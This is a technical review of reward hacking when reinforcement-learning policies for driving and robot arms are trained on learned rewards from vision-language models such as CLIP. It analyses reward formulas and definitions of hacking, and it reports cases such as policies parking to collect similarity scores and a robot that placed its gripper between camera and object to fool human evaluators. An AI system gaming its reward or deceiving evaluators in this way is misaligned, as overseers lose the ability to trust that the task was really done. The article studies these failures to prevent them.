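# Reward hacking of learned auxiliary rewards in driving and robot reinforcement learning

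## Learned auxiliary rewards and what counts as hacking one

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Reward hacking occurs when the controller learns behaviour that raises the reward without doing the task its designers intended. The problem matters more in driving and robotics now that engineers often use a learned model to compute some or all of the reward from camera images. Such a model makes mistakes, and training pushes the controller to exploit any that raise its reward.

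Suppose a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, has to reach a junction. Several times a second a program takes in the camera image and the car's speed and puts out a steering angle and a throttle setting. This learned rule from observations to actions is the policy. After every action the simulator issues a reward, for instance 1 on arrival at the junction and 0 at every other moment. Training maximises the return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards over the whole episode:

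$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an arrival after 200 steps adds about 0.13 to the return and an arrival after 400 steps about 0.02, so taking longer lowers the return. The return also varies between episodes with traffic and chance, so comparisons between policies use the expected return, written $J(\pi)$ for a policy $\pi$.

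Nothing obliges the designer to take the reward from the simulator. A reward model is a learned model that assigns the reward itself, from images, video or state. When its output comes on top of a reward for the task, it is an auxiliary reward. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FuRL*, use this sum for a robot arm, and its general form is

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \rho \cdot r_t^{\text{aux}}$$

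where the weight $\rho$ sets how much the learned term counts. Some experiments drop the task reward and train on the learned score alone.

Designers add the learned term partly because task rewards are sparse. Fu and colleagues worked with tasks that give a reward of 1 on success and 0 otherwise. Until the arm succeeds once by luck, every attempt gets 0, and the training algorithm cannot rank a near miss above an attempt that was far off. A reward model that scores every frame makes that ranking possible, provided its scores rise as the arm gets closer to finishing.

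In driving, a second reason is that "good driving" rests on tacit knowledge that people have trouble putting into a formula, as Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *VLM-RL*. Engineers usually write a reward by hand from terms for speed, lane keeping and collisions, then adjust the weights by trial and error. An instruction such as "Put carrot in bowl" names an end state that anyone can check, while "drive safely" does not. The reward in a manipulation task is therefore often the true outcome, though sparse, whereas the reward in a driving task is already an approximation, so a policy can score well on it and still drive badly.

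### How a model turns images into a reward

Much of this work takes its auxiliary reward from a vision-language model (VLM), a model trained on images and text together. CLIP, the one that recurs most often, consists of two neural networks. One turns a sentence into a vector, that is, a list of numbers; the other turns an image into a vector of the same length. Training runs over pairs of images and captions and adjusts both networks at once, so that an image and its own caption end up pointing in nearly the same direction and mismatched pairs point apart. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used the result as a reward without any further training of CLIP. The designer writes a language goal $l$, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and at each step the policy receives the cosine of the angle between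 the goal's vector and the vector of the current camera image $o_t$:

$$r_t^{\text{CLIP}} = \frac{\Phi_L(l) \cdot \Phi_I(o_t)}{\lVert \Phi_L(l) \rVert \, \lVert \Phi_I(o_t) \rVert}$$

$\Phi_L$ and $\Phi_I$ are the language and image networks. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and it doesn't depend on their lengths.

This similarity score depends only on one frame and one sentence, so it doesn't measure whether the car is making progress. If the language goal is "the road is clear", a car parked on an empty road and a car driving along it produce almost the same image, so they receive almost the same reward throughout the episode.

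Newer reward models take in a sequence of frames together with the instruction, so their input at least shows movement. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies on two such models. One of them, Robometer, receives eight frames from an attempt and outputs a probability that the robot has succeeded by the last frame. The other, RoboReward-8B, grades the attempt from 1 to 5, which Luo and colleagues mapped to a 0 to 1 scale. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) built a model that goes through the video step by step. Its input at each step is the goal, the first frame, a window of recent frames and its own previous progress estimate. It writes out what has changed since the last step and then gives a new estimate between −100 and 100, which is clipped and rescaled to produce the reward.

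### Definitions of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered what they describe as the first formal definition. They call the reward used in training the proxy and the reward that expresses what the designers want the true reward. Reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. Underneath lies a property of the two reward functions, which are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

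$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

A move from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, doing that alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, though the owner would prefer the latter. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists. Leaving something out of a reward is therefore sometimes harmless, but it is hard to tell when by inspection.

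The condition is very easy to meet. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set includes all stochastic policies, any two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. No image-text score will rank all driving policies exactly as a good instructor would, so practically every learned reward in this field is hackable. Whether training reaches the bad policy is an empirical question. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Pan and others in which optimising hand-built proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. They report that when hacking occurs, both rewards typically rise at first, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising.

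Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider this definition too restrictive about which proxies count as safe. They also want a definition to exclude rewards that nobody would have chosen as a proxy, such as the true reward with its sign flipped, and to specify how bad the outcome must be. They therefore define hacking relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward qualifies as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces, and hacking has occurred if the optimised policy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts a version of this definition and also describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

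Laidlaw and colleagues' threshold suits a policy that was decent to begin with, but it fits much robot work badly. An arm that starts from random movements succeeds at nothing, so hacking cannot lower its success rate. The definitions above require a fall in performance, but roboticists tend to use the term whenever the reward model scores the robot as successful (high perceived success) and its actual success is low, as Schroeder and colleagues do. Most driving and robot papers also need this looser sense, in which hacking means raising the reward by behaviour that does not achieve the task, because few of them start from a policy worth preserving.

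Neither sense of hacking covers a policy that gets better in one way and worse in another. When Luo and colleagues trained policies to open a particular drawer, the policies succeeded more often but also opened the wrong drawer more often. Because the true success rate rose, checking whether it fell or stayed low would miss the problem.

### Perceived against true success

Crossing the two quantities gives four cases.

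| | True success high | True success low |
|---|---|---|
| **Perceived success high** | The policy has learned the task | Reward hacking, if training raised the score |
| **Perceived success low** | The reward model misses real successes | Signal-limited failure |

The hacking cell includes its condition because some reward models give high scores to nearly everything. If the untrained policy already scores well, training has not exploited the reward model, which is merely useless. The cut-off for a "high" score is also a choice, so the same run could fall in different cells in two studies with different cut-offs.

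In a signal-limited failure, the policy learns little because the reward model gives low or flat scores. Rocamonde and colleagues found a clear example in MountainCar, a toy benchmark in which a car has to reach the top of a hill. With the benchmark's plain graphics, the CLIP score peaked roughly at the summit but was poorly shaped on the way up, and they could not train a successful policy on it. When they added realistic textures to the hill and the car, and a second sentence describing the neutral scene to filter out irrelevant features, training reached 100% success at most settings. The policy in the failed runs had no loophole to exploit, so calling them reward hacking would lead an engineer to the wrong fix.

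Exploration failure is harder to distinguish from hacking because it can produce behaviour that looks exactly the same. Fu and colleagues trained a simulated arm to open a door in Meta-World, a benchmark of manipulation tasks. The gripper moved to where it would have been after opening the door, without touching the handle, and got stuck there. The arm never opened the door during training, so the policy never received the task reward and had only the similarity score to learn from. Whether this counts as hacking depends on the return that the same reward model would give a genuine opening. If the stuck arm gets a higher return than an expert that opens the door, the policy is hacking the reward, and stronger optimisation will only entrench the behaviour. If the expert's return is higher, the arm is in a local optimum, where every small change lowers the return even though a more distant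 behaviour would raise it, and wider exploration may free it. Fu and colleagues treat their case as a local optimum, with inaccurate scores hindering exploration. When they scored an expert on another task, pressing a button, the similarity score tracked its progress only loosely, so it can't be assumed for any given task which return is higher.

Random noise in the reward also produces behavior that looks like hacking. Schroeder and colleagues describe arms that hover near an object, repeatedly tap a handle or keep regrasping while predicted progress stays low. The scores show that the arm earns almost nothing and is drifting among states the reward does not distinguish, though a viewer of the video might suspect it of collecting a bonus for proximity.

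Noise can also inflate perceived success, which Schroeder and colleagues compute by taking the highest predicted progress in each episode and averaging it over episodes. If the scores of 100 frames had independent, normally distributed errors, the highest would lie about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean even for a policy that did nothing. A hack exploits an error that the policy can reproduce reliably. Scoring fresh episodes of the trained and initial policies in the same way distinguishes hacking from noise, because noise inflates both scores about equally.

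To claim hacking, an experimenter therefore needs, at a minimum, the learned score and the true outcome for the initial policy, the trained policy and checkpoints in between, with $r^{\text{task}}$ and $r^{\text{aux}}$ logged separately. The experimenter also needs the scores of known successes and a count of each kind of failure, because an overall success rate doesn't show which failures involved the wrong drawer. A control run also helps. Luo and colleagues trained the same initial policy with the same algorithm on the simulator's own completion signal, so any difference between the runs came from the reward. Such a control is of little use if the initial policy never succeeds, because training on the sparse signal then fails too, for lack of exploration.

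The true outcome has to come from a source the reward model cannot influence. Luo and colleagues read it from joint positions and contacts in the simulator. Rocamonde and colleagues had no such measure for the poses of a simulated humanoid, so one of them labeled 100 trajectories per task. They counted a trajectory as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of the time steps, and warned that this protocol was basic and possibly biased.

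Human labels carry a further risk when the people watch the same camera view as the reward model, and the best-known robot example of reward hacking arose this way. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) fitted a reward model to human choices between pairs of clips one to two seconds long. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the summed predicted rewards of two clips, the modeled probability that a person prefers the first is $e^{R_1}/(e^{R_1}+e^{R_2})$, and training adjusts the rewards to fit the choices. Two clips that people cannot tell apart therefore end up with about the same reward. In the video game Pong, the researchers could compare results with the true score. A reward model fitted only to comparisons from the start of training sometimes led to a policy that kept rallies going indefinitely, avoiding losing points but never scoring.

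The robot example comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced the work, not from that paper. The post includes an animation but no numbers. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object placed its manipulator between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it. Skalse and colleagues describe this as a trick on the reward model, but in the original account the robot deceived the human evaluators, and the reward model learned from their answers. OpenAI addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth.

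## Turning image-text similarity into a driving reward

To train a driving policy on CLIP similarity, a designer has to choose an image, one or more sentences to compare it with, and a formula that turns the cosine similarities into a reward at each step. Huang and colleagues tried five formulas in the same CARLA town. One was their own, VLM-RL, and the other four were earlier formulas that they adapted as baselines. In the formulas below, $s_t(l)$ is the similarity between the image at step $t$ and the sentence $l$.

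### Five formulas

VLM-SR, which Baumli and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives a yes-or-no reward. The program scores the image against the goal sentence and some alternatives, then applies a softmax, which turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. It pays a reward of 1 if the goal sentence's share exceeds a threshold $\theta$, and 0 otherwise:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{\tau s_t(l)}}{\sum_{l' \in L} e^{\tau s_t(l')}}, \qquad r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p_t > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

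Here $L$ is the set of candidate sentences, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the softmax magnifies small differences. A threshold suits tasks with a definite end state, which driving lacks. If an empty street is enough for "the road is clear" to exceed the threshold, the car gets a reward of 1 at every step, whether it drives or stands still. If the threshold is too high, the car gets 0 whatever it does.

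In RoboCLIP, also from 2023, Sontakke and colleagues scored a whole episode at once. A video model $\Phi_V$ turns the frames into a single vector, and the policy receives one reward at the end:

$$r_T = \cos\big(\Phi_V(o_1, \dots, o_T),\ \Phi_L(l)\big), \qquad r_t = 0 \ \text{ for } t < T$$

A video vector can register motion, but one vector represents the entire drive, so a long stretch of ordinary driving could mask a second of collision. Huang and colleagues, citing the complexity of driving, replaced the video with single frames and used $r_t = s_t(l)$ as the reward at every step. Their RoboCLIP baseline is therefore the plain similarity score, and its results are not evidence about video rewards.

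VLM-RM is the method of Rocamonde and colleagues, who used a second, neutral sentence to filter out irrelevant features. For driving, the neutral baseline might be "a car" and the goal "a car is driving safely". Let $v_t$, $g$ and $b$ be the vectors of the image, the goal and the baseline, each scaled to length 1, and let $\text{proj}(v_t)$ be the point nearest to $v_t$ on the line through $b$ and $g$. The reward is

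$$r_t = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big\lVert \alpha\,\text{proj}(v_t) + (1-\alpha)\,v_t - g \big\rVert^2$$

With $\alpha = 0$, this equals the ordinary cosine. With $\alpha = 1$, only the image's position along the line counts, which removes features that the two sentences share, such as the presence of a car. The reward then depends on whatever distinguishes captions about safe driving from captions about cars, which in pictures from the web could just as easily be an open road in daylight as anything the driver does.

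Ye and colleagues took the opposite approach in LORD (2024). They argued that undesired states such as collisions are more concrete than desired ones and therefore easier to specify. Their reward is one minus the similarity to a negative goal:

$$r_t = 1 - s_t(l_{\text{neg}})$$

If the negative goal describes a collision, any scene without one should score well, even if the car is parked, facing the wrong way or on the pavement. The size of the reward also favours inaction. Suppose the similarity is 0.2 in an ordinary scene and 0.3 in a crash. Every ordinary step then earns a reward of 0.8, which with $\gamma = 0.99$ adds up to a return of about 80 over a long episode. Huang and colleagues end an episode when the car collides, so a crash after 50 steps cuts the return to about 32. Nearly all of that loss comes from missing the later rewards, and only about 0.06 comes from the higher similarity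 in the crash scene. A car that never moves is unlikely to crash and lose those rewards, and in their experiments the policy trained on LORD's reward alone stayed almost stationary. They also end an episode after more than 90 consecutive seconds below 1 km/h, but a car could avoid this by creeping forward now and then.

VLM-RL uses a positive and a negative goal together, which Huang and colleagues call a contrasting language goal. Their positive example is "the road is clear with no car accidents" and their negative one "two cars have collided with each other on the road". The reward is a weighted difference:

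$$r_t = w\, s_t(l_{\text{pos}}) - (1-w)\, s_t(l_{\text{neg}}), \qquad w = 0.5$$

If $p$ and $n$ are the two sentence vectors, scaled to length 1, this equals $\tfrac{1}{2}\, v_t \cdot (p - n)$. Only the direction from the negative sentence to the positive one matters, so content common to both, such as roads and cars, largely cancels. VLM-RM with $\alpha = 1$ and the negative sentence as its baseline would rank images in the same order, as long as no image lies beyond the goal on the line. Even with the subtraction, a car at rest on an empty street should earn close to the best available score, because it matches the positive sentence and not the negative one.

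### What a frame and a sentence leave out

A single frame does not show speed. Intentions are nearly as hard to see, since a pedestrian waiting at the kerb and one about to step off it may look alike until the next few frames. In *DriveVLM-RL*, the successor to VLM-RL, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) list pedestrians' trajectories and intentions among the things that a score based on fixed sentences cannot capture.

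A model that reads several frames would help, but it is slow. Huang, Sheng and colleagues put the delay at 500 to 2,000 milliseconds per query, and training needs millions of rewards. They therefore run an object detector on the front camera image and use a large VLM only when it finds people, bicycles, motorcycles or animals. The VLM reads the latest frames and writes a sentence about the risk. CLIP then scores the current camera image against the fixed positive goal and this sentence, which serves as the negative goal, and the result is added to the fixed-sentence score. The detector triggered the VLM on about 11% of frames in sparse scenes and 66% in dense traffic.

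The reward now depends on motion, but only through the wording of the risk sentence. "A pedestrian is crossing the road ahead" fits the image whether the car has stopped for her or is driving straight at her. Unless the VLM writes a different sentence for each case, the car receives about the same reward in both.

The fixed sentences also describe the state of the road, not how the driver responds to it. Huang and colleagues plotted the similarities over an episode in which the car came up behind a stationary vehicle, slowed, stopped, and drove on when that vehicle left. During the approach, similarity to the positive sentence fell and similarity to the negative one rose. Both trends reversed when the road ahead cleared. The car behaved correctly apart from slightly late braking and a moment of hard acceleration, but its score fell because there was a vehicle in front of it. VLM-RL relies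 on measurements of the car's own state to credit the stop. A policy trained on the similarity alone would do best to keep away from other cars, most easily by staying out of traffic.

A better image model would not close this gap. *VLM-RM* (2023), a post about the method of Rocamonde and colleagues, reports difficulty teaching a simulated humanoid to stand on one leg or cross its arms, which it attributes to the limits of the CLIP models used. That explanation is plausible for a pose, because the image shows everything that matters. But even a perfect model would give a high score to a parked car with a clear road ahead.

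### The image given to CLIP

It is unclear which image VLM-RL scores. Huang and colleagues write that they resize CARLA's camera images to 224 × 224 pixels for CLIP, and they list camera input among the differences between their method and LORD. Their training procedure also stores a raw image for CLIP separately from the policy's processed input, which includes a bird's-eye map of lanes, drivable areas and traffic. But they use bird's-eye views to illustrate the side collision on which they compare the scores of several CLIP models. One of their ablations changes the bird's-eye view given to the policy, so it does not show which image CLIP scores.

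In DriveVLM-RL, Huang and colleagues state that CLIP receives the bird's-eye view for the fixed sentences, because a view from above shows spatial relations without one object hiding another. The pair of goals and the weights of 0.5 are the same as in the original method. The wording of the 2024 paper suggests that the original method used camera images. These could include overhead views, since a simulator can place a camera above the car, so anyone reproducing the reward should test both views.

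The view determines which failures can lower the score. A forward camera does not normally show its own car, so a crash appears at most as another vehicle filling the frame, and an impact from behind does not appear at all. An overhead view shows both vehicles, but as boxes on a colour-coded map. The CLIP model in VLM-RL was trained on 2.32 billion English image-text pairs, presumably few of which contained such maps, so what it learned from pictures of collisions may not apply to them.

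For driving, this mismatch is inferred rather than measured. The closest evidence is the MountainCar experiment by Rocamonde and colleagues, but MountainCar is a toy task very different from street driving, and the improvement came from textures and a second sentence together. The experiment is reason enough to check the rendering, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how much is lost in CARLA.

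### How little the scores differ

Huang and colleagues did measure one weakness, the small gap in score between good and bad scenes. They used four CLIP models to compute the contrasting score on a sequence in which the car collides with another from the side. The score from the smallest model, ViT-B-32 (86 million parameters), fluctuated around −0.02 and hardly changed during the crash. The score from the largest, ViT-bigG-14 (over a billion parameters), fell to −0.14 between steps 30 and 50, then recovered as the vehicles separated. Resolution may explain part of the difference, since ViT-B-32 divides a 224-pixel image into 49 patches and ViT-bigG-14 into 256. The test shows that a CLIP score can stay almost unchanged during a crash, but one collision is not enough to estimate how often this happens with small models.

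They also plotted the two similarities separately for three failures that they chose as representative.

| Failure | Similarity to positive goal | Similarity to negative goal | Contrasting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end collision | Fell | Rose | Fell |
| Side collision | No significant fall | Peaked | Dipped |
| Leaving the road | Fell | Fell | Almost flat |

A reward based only on the positive sentence would have missed the side collision, but subtracting similarity to the negative sentence captured it. When the car left the road, the reward would have correctly fallen without the subtraction, but similarity to the negative sentence also fell and cancelled the effect. Huang and colleagues attribute the flat score to the wording of the goals, which mentions collisions but not road boundaries. These plots show scoring errors in particular episodes, but they don't show whether a policy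 learns to exploit them. The paper's rules limit the damage by ending an episode once the car strays more than 3 metres from the centre line.

Because the scores vary so little, VLM-RL stretches them. It cuts off everything below −0.03 and above 0 and rescales the rest to run from 0 to 1:

$$r'_t = \frac{\text{clip}(r_t, -0.03, 0) + 0.03}{0.03}$$

The window covers 1.5% of the range from −1 to 1 that the formula allows. Inside it, rescaling multiplies every difference, including errors, by about 33. If a change in lighting shifts the raw score by 0.003, the rescaled score moves by 0.1. All scores below the window become 0, so a scene at −0.04 and the crash at −0.14 get the same rescaled score.

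Rescaling also changes the sign of the score. A raw score of −0.02 at every step adds up to a return of about −2 over a long episode. A policy trained directly on that score could do better by crashing at once, because the episode would end after a single step at −0.14. After rescaling, no step has a negative reward, which removes the incentive to crash early but creates one to prolong the episode. One algorithm in the appendix gives the rescaling as one minus the clipped score, which would produce rewards between 1 and 1.03 that fall as the scene improves. This is probably a slip, since the main text and the full training algorithm both use the formula above.

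### VLM-RL's Theorem 1

Huang and colleagues support the contrasting reward with Theorem 1. They assume that CLIP's vectors accurately capture the content of observations and sentences, and state that maximising the reward then encourages the policy to increase its similarity to the positive goal and decrease its similarity to the negative goal. They conclude that the learned policy achieves the desired driving behaviour and avoids the undesired kind.

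The proof compares two possible next states. Its first step is that the state with the larger value of positive similarity minus negative similarity has the larger reward. Its second is that repeated updates steer the policy towards that state. With equal weights, the first step only restates the definition of the reward, and with unequal weights it can be false. A larger difference also does not require both similarities to improve. If the positive similarity falls from 0.25 to 0.22 and the negative one from 0.25 to 0.18, the score rises by 0.02 although the scene has moved away from the positive goal.

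The larger problem is that a scene can match a sentence without showing good driving. A policy can hack this reward in two ways. It can find scenes that CLIP scores wrongly, such as a crash whose image vector lies close to "the road is clear". The theorem excludes these errors by assuming accurate vectors, even though the same paper documents a crash that barely changes ViT-B-32's output. The policy can also find scenes that CLIP scores correctly and that satisfy the sentence without any driving. Assuming accurate vectors does not exclude these scenes, because even a perfectly accurate model would give the parked car a high score. The theorem's conclusion therefore also requires assuming that every scene matching the positive goal and not the negative one shows good driving. Together, the two assumptions amount to assuming that the reward cannot be hacked, so the theorem is not evidence that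 it cannot.

Huang and colleagues argue in an appendix that two sentences make the reward more robust than one. They prove that a small change in the image vector changes the reward by no more than the size of that change. However, their lemma gives the same bound for a single sentence, so the bound does not show that two are more robust. This smoothness is also a drawback, because a car that stops just short of another and a car that touches it produce nearly the same image, and if their image vectors are close, so are their rewards.

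In DriveVLM-RL, Huang and colleagues go further and claim that a contrasting goal discriminates strictly better than a single goal. They argue that two images with the same positive similarity can still have different contrasting scores. This is true, but images with different positive similarities can also have nearly the same contrasting score, as happened in the episode where the car left the road.

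### Prompts that name the driver's action

*Found-RL* (Qu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces sentences about the road with sentences about what the car is doing. It identifies two faults in CLIP scores. The first is dynamic blindness: CLIP cannot detect the vehicle's own state, such as its speed, or fine numerical differences, such as a throttle of 0.99 against 1.0. The second is probability dilution: a softmax over a large set of sentences gives even the right one only a small share of the probability.

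To fix this, they take the missing information from the simulator and write it into the prompts. Each prompt combines one of four speed ranges and one of six navigation commands, such as turning left at the intersection, with an action, described by one of six grades of braking and acceleration and one of five grades of steering. This makes 720 sentences, of which 30 match any given speed and command. At each step the program compares the image with only those 30. When the car is stationary, for example, all 30 sentences include the fact that it has stopped, and they differ in what it does next.

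Let $c_t$ be the current speed range and command, and $T_{c_t,a}$ the sentence for action $a$ in that context. The share of action $a$ is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\tau s_t(T_{c_t,a})}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\tau s_t(T_{c_t,a'})}}$$

where the sum runs over the 30 candidates. The reward depends on how far the action $a_t$ that the policy took stands out from its strongest rival:

$$m_t = \max\Big(0,\ P(a_t) - \max_{a \notin N(a_t)} P(a)\Big)$$

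The set $N(a_t)$ contains the action and its near-synonyms, so "braking" does not compete with "braking hard". Finally, the program subtracts the running mean of this margin, divides by its running standard deviation, and clips the result to between −1 and 1. It then multiplies the clipped value by a weight and adds it to the ordinary driving reward.

The formulas show why selecting 30 sentences could matter. Suppose the image holds no information about speed or command. Each action then has 24 versions with equal similarity, and in a softmax over all 720 sentences each version gets a twenty-fourth of the share it would have among 30. This uniform reduction would do little harm, because the last step rescales the margin. Competition between versions of the same action would do more harm. The image cannot distinguish "braking" at high speed from "braking" at moderate speed, so the margin would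 shrink to almost nothing.

Conditional prompts should also deal better with the parked car. A competent driver would accelerate on an empty road, so a car that idles there should earn no margin. The program also subtracts the running mean, so a policy cannot keep earning reward from a constant score as it can under LORD. But the prompts still don't enable CLIP to distinguish a throttle of 0.99 from 1.0. They avoid the distinction by counting any throttle above 0.8 as "accelerating fast". The margin is also largest where the right action is obvious, so a policy might collect the bonus by lingering in simple situations, such as a wait at a red light, though Qu and colleagues do not report such a case.

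They also fine-tuned CLIP on data from expert driving programs in CARLA, pairing images with captions built from the car's speed, command and action. This reduces the mismatch between driving images and the web pictures CLIP was first trained on. The fine-tuning data for their models totalled about 1.37 million steps. On 20,000 held-out samples, the fine-tuned model usually picked the right action from the 30 candidates. Most of its errors confused neighbouring grades, such as "braking" and "braking hard", and it hardly ever mistook left for right. Every test sample included the correct speed and command, and Qu and colleagues did not repeat the test with all 720 sentences or with prompts that omit the speed. The results are therefore evidence that the finished score can recognise expert actions, but they don't measure dynamic blindness or probability dilution. Both diagnoses remain plausible,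 but no experiment in the paper isolates either one.

Qu and colleagues left a short stretch of steps before every collision out of the training data, so the model saw few moments in which a crash becomes imminent. An untrained policy will reach such moments often, and they are where a driving reward most needs to be right. During reinforcement learning, the average margin rose for about 300,000 steps and then levelled off. They interpret this as the policy making fewer gross errors, such as turning against the navigation command. The curve alone cannot confirm that interpretation, because the reward being optimised depends on the margin, which would also rise if the policy had found a way to exploit it.

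## Combining the learned score with the task reward

When a similarity score is added to a task reward, the score can outweigh a much larger reward for arrival, which the designer may not expect. The policy receives the score, a fraction of a point, at every step. It receives the arrival reward only once, perhaps hundreds of steps later, and discounting reduces that reward's contribution to the return.

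### Why a parked car can earn more than a moving one

Take a constructed example with a discount factor of 0.99. A car parked on an empty road earns a similarity reward of 0.6 at every step. Driving produces slightly better images, so a moving car earns 0.7, but at each step it has a probability $h$ of crashing, and a crash ends the episode. The parked car never crashes, so its return is $0.6/(1-0.99) = 60$. The return $V$ of the moving car satisfies

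$$V = 0.7 + 0.99\,(1-h)\,V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \frac{0.7}{0.01 + 0.99\,h}$$

Driving is worth 70 without crashes. At a crash rate of $h \approx 0.0017$, it is worth 60, the same as parking. At any higher crash rate, parking is worth more, even though every frame of driving scores higher than every frame of standing still.

That break-even rate is one crash in about 600 steps, or about 1.7 per 1,000. Huang and colleagues run the CARLA server for VLM-RL at 15 frames per second. If the policy acted once per frame, the break-even rate would mean a crash every 40 seconds. A policy early in training crashes far more often. Even at the end of training, the policies in their comparison that averaged at least 14 km/h had between 0.76 and 6.2 collisions per 1,000 steps, and most had more than 1.7.

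A task reward of 10 for reaching a destination 300 steps away is worth only $10 \times 0.99^{300} \approx 0.49$ at the start of the drive, less than the parked car receives in a single step. The risk of crashing on the way reduces its expected value further, so adding it raises the break-even crash rate only from 0.00168 to 0.00174.

Lowering the weight $\rho$ on the learned score helps only to a limited extent. At a hundredth of the original weight, the parked car's return is 0.6 and the break-even rate is still only about 0.0047. At that weight, the learned rewards for driving and parking differ by 0.001 per step, which gives the policy little of the guidance the score was added to provide. A higher discount factor makes the task reward count for more, but it also increases the loss from a crash, because the car forfeits a longer stream of scores. With a discount factor of 0.999, the break-even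 rate falls to about 0.0002.

Rules about when an episode ends can make the problem worse. If arrival ends the episode, a car about to arrive can collect 10 or stop just short and keep a return of 60. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the car a new route whenever it arrives, until it has covered 3,000 metres. Their 90-second limit on standing still does little to discourage parking. At 15 steps a second, it takes effect only after 1,350 steps, and anything the parked car could earn after that is worth less than 0.0001 when discounted to the start. A collision penalty also makes the problem worse. In the example, a penalty of 10 lowers the break-even crash rate to 0.0014, and a penalty of 100 lowers it to 0.0006.

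### How the sign of the reward changes the best policy

Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change how policies rank if all episodes have the same length, because every policy gains the same total. But when a crash can end an episode early, a policy that survives longer collects the constant more often. Here is the same example with a crash probability of 0.002 per step.

| Change to every reward | Return from parking | Return from driving | Return from crashing on the first step |
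|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 58.4 | 0.7 |
| Subtract 0.6 | 0 | 8.3 | 0.1 |
| Subtract 0.8 | −20 | −8.3 | −0.1 |

In the top row, the best policy is to park. In the middle row it is to drive, and in the bottom row it is to crash immediately. Yet in all three rows, a moving car earns 0.1 more per step than a parked car. The zero point of a similarity score has no meaning for driving because it depends on the sentences, the CLIP model and the rescaling. A designer can therefore pick one of these policies without knowing it.

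Hand-written rewards have the same problem. TIRL, a baseline in Huang and colleagues' comparison, gives −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and the car trained on it stood still. No policy can earn more than 0 under that reward, so standing still is a global optimum, not just a local one as Huang and colleagues describe it. Better exploration would therefore not have fixed the problem.

Adversarial imitation learning can have a closely related bias. It trains a classifier to tell an expert's behaviour from the policy's, and the policy's reward increases with the probability $D$ that the classifier assigns to "expert". Both $-\log(1-D)$ and $\log D$ rise with $D$, so either could serve as the reward, but the first is always positive and the second always negative. Kostrikov and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that a positive reward favours long episodes and a negative one favours short episodes,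 whatever the expert did. In a task that mostly requires staying upright, a policy trained with the positive reward can seem to have learned from the expert when it has mainly learned to prolong the episode.

Their remedy was to learn a reward for the state that follows the end of an episode, which ordinary training implicitly sets to zero. In the parked-car example, if the crashed car kept receiving 0.5 per step forever, a plausible score for a crash scene, the break-even crash rate would rise from 0.0017 to about 0.01. A crash would then reduce the return only by lowering the score, not by also eliminating all later rewards.

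This hidden penalty also complicates a claim about DriveVLM-RL. Huang and colleagues removed its explicit collision penalty, found that collision rates stayed low, and credited semantic risk reasoning alone. But the remaining rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a collision ends the episode, so at a discount factor of 0.99 the agent can still lose a return of up to 100 by crashing. A control run with the same termination conditions and vehicle-state terms, but with the learned score replaced by a constant, would show how much the score contributed.

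### Potential-based shaping

There is a way to add a learned score without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from a potential, a function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to every state. When the policy moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the task reward plus

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The policy thus earns something for reaching a better state and pays it back on leaving. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted extra rewards telescope:

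$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

For instance, $\gamma\,\Phi(s_1)$ is added at the first step and subtracted at the second, and the terms for every other intermediate state cancel in the same way. If the episode never ends and $\Phi$ is bounded, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero. If the episode ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. Either way, the extra rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is fixed before the policy takes its first action. All policies gain or lose the same amount, so the best policy for the task reward is still the best.

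Ng and colleagues also show that adding any reward other than the difference form may make a worse policy optimal, without further assumptions about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends this result by characterising all the transformations that preserve optimal policies. Potential-based shaping preserves the whole ranking of policies, so by the theorem of Skalse and colleagues it does not make the task reward hackable.

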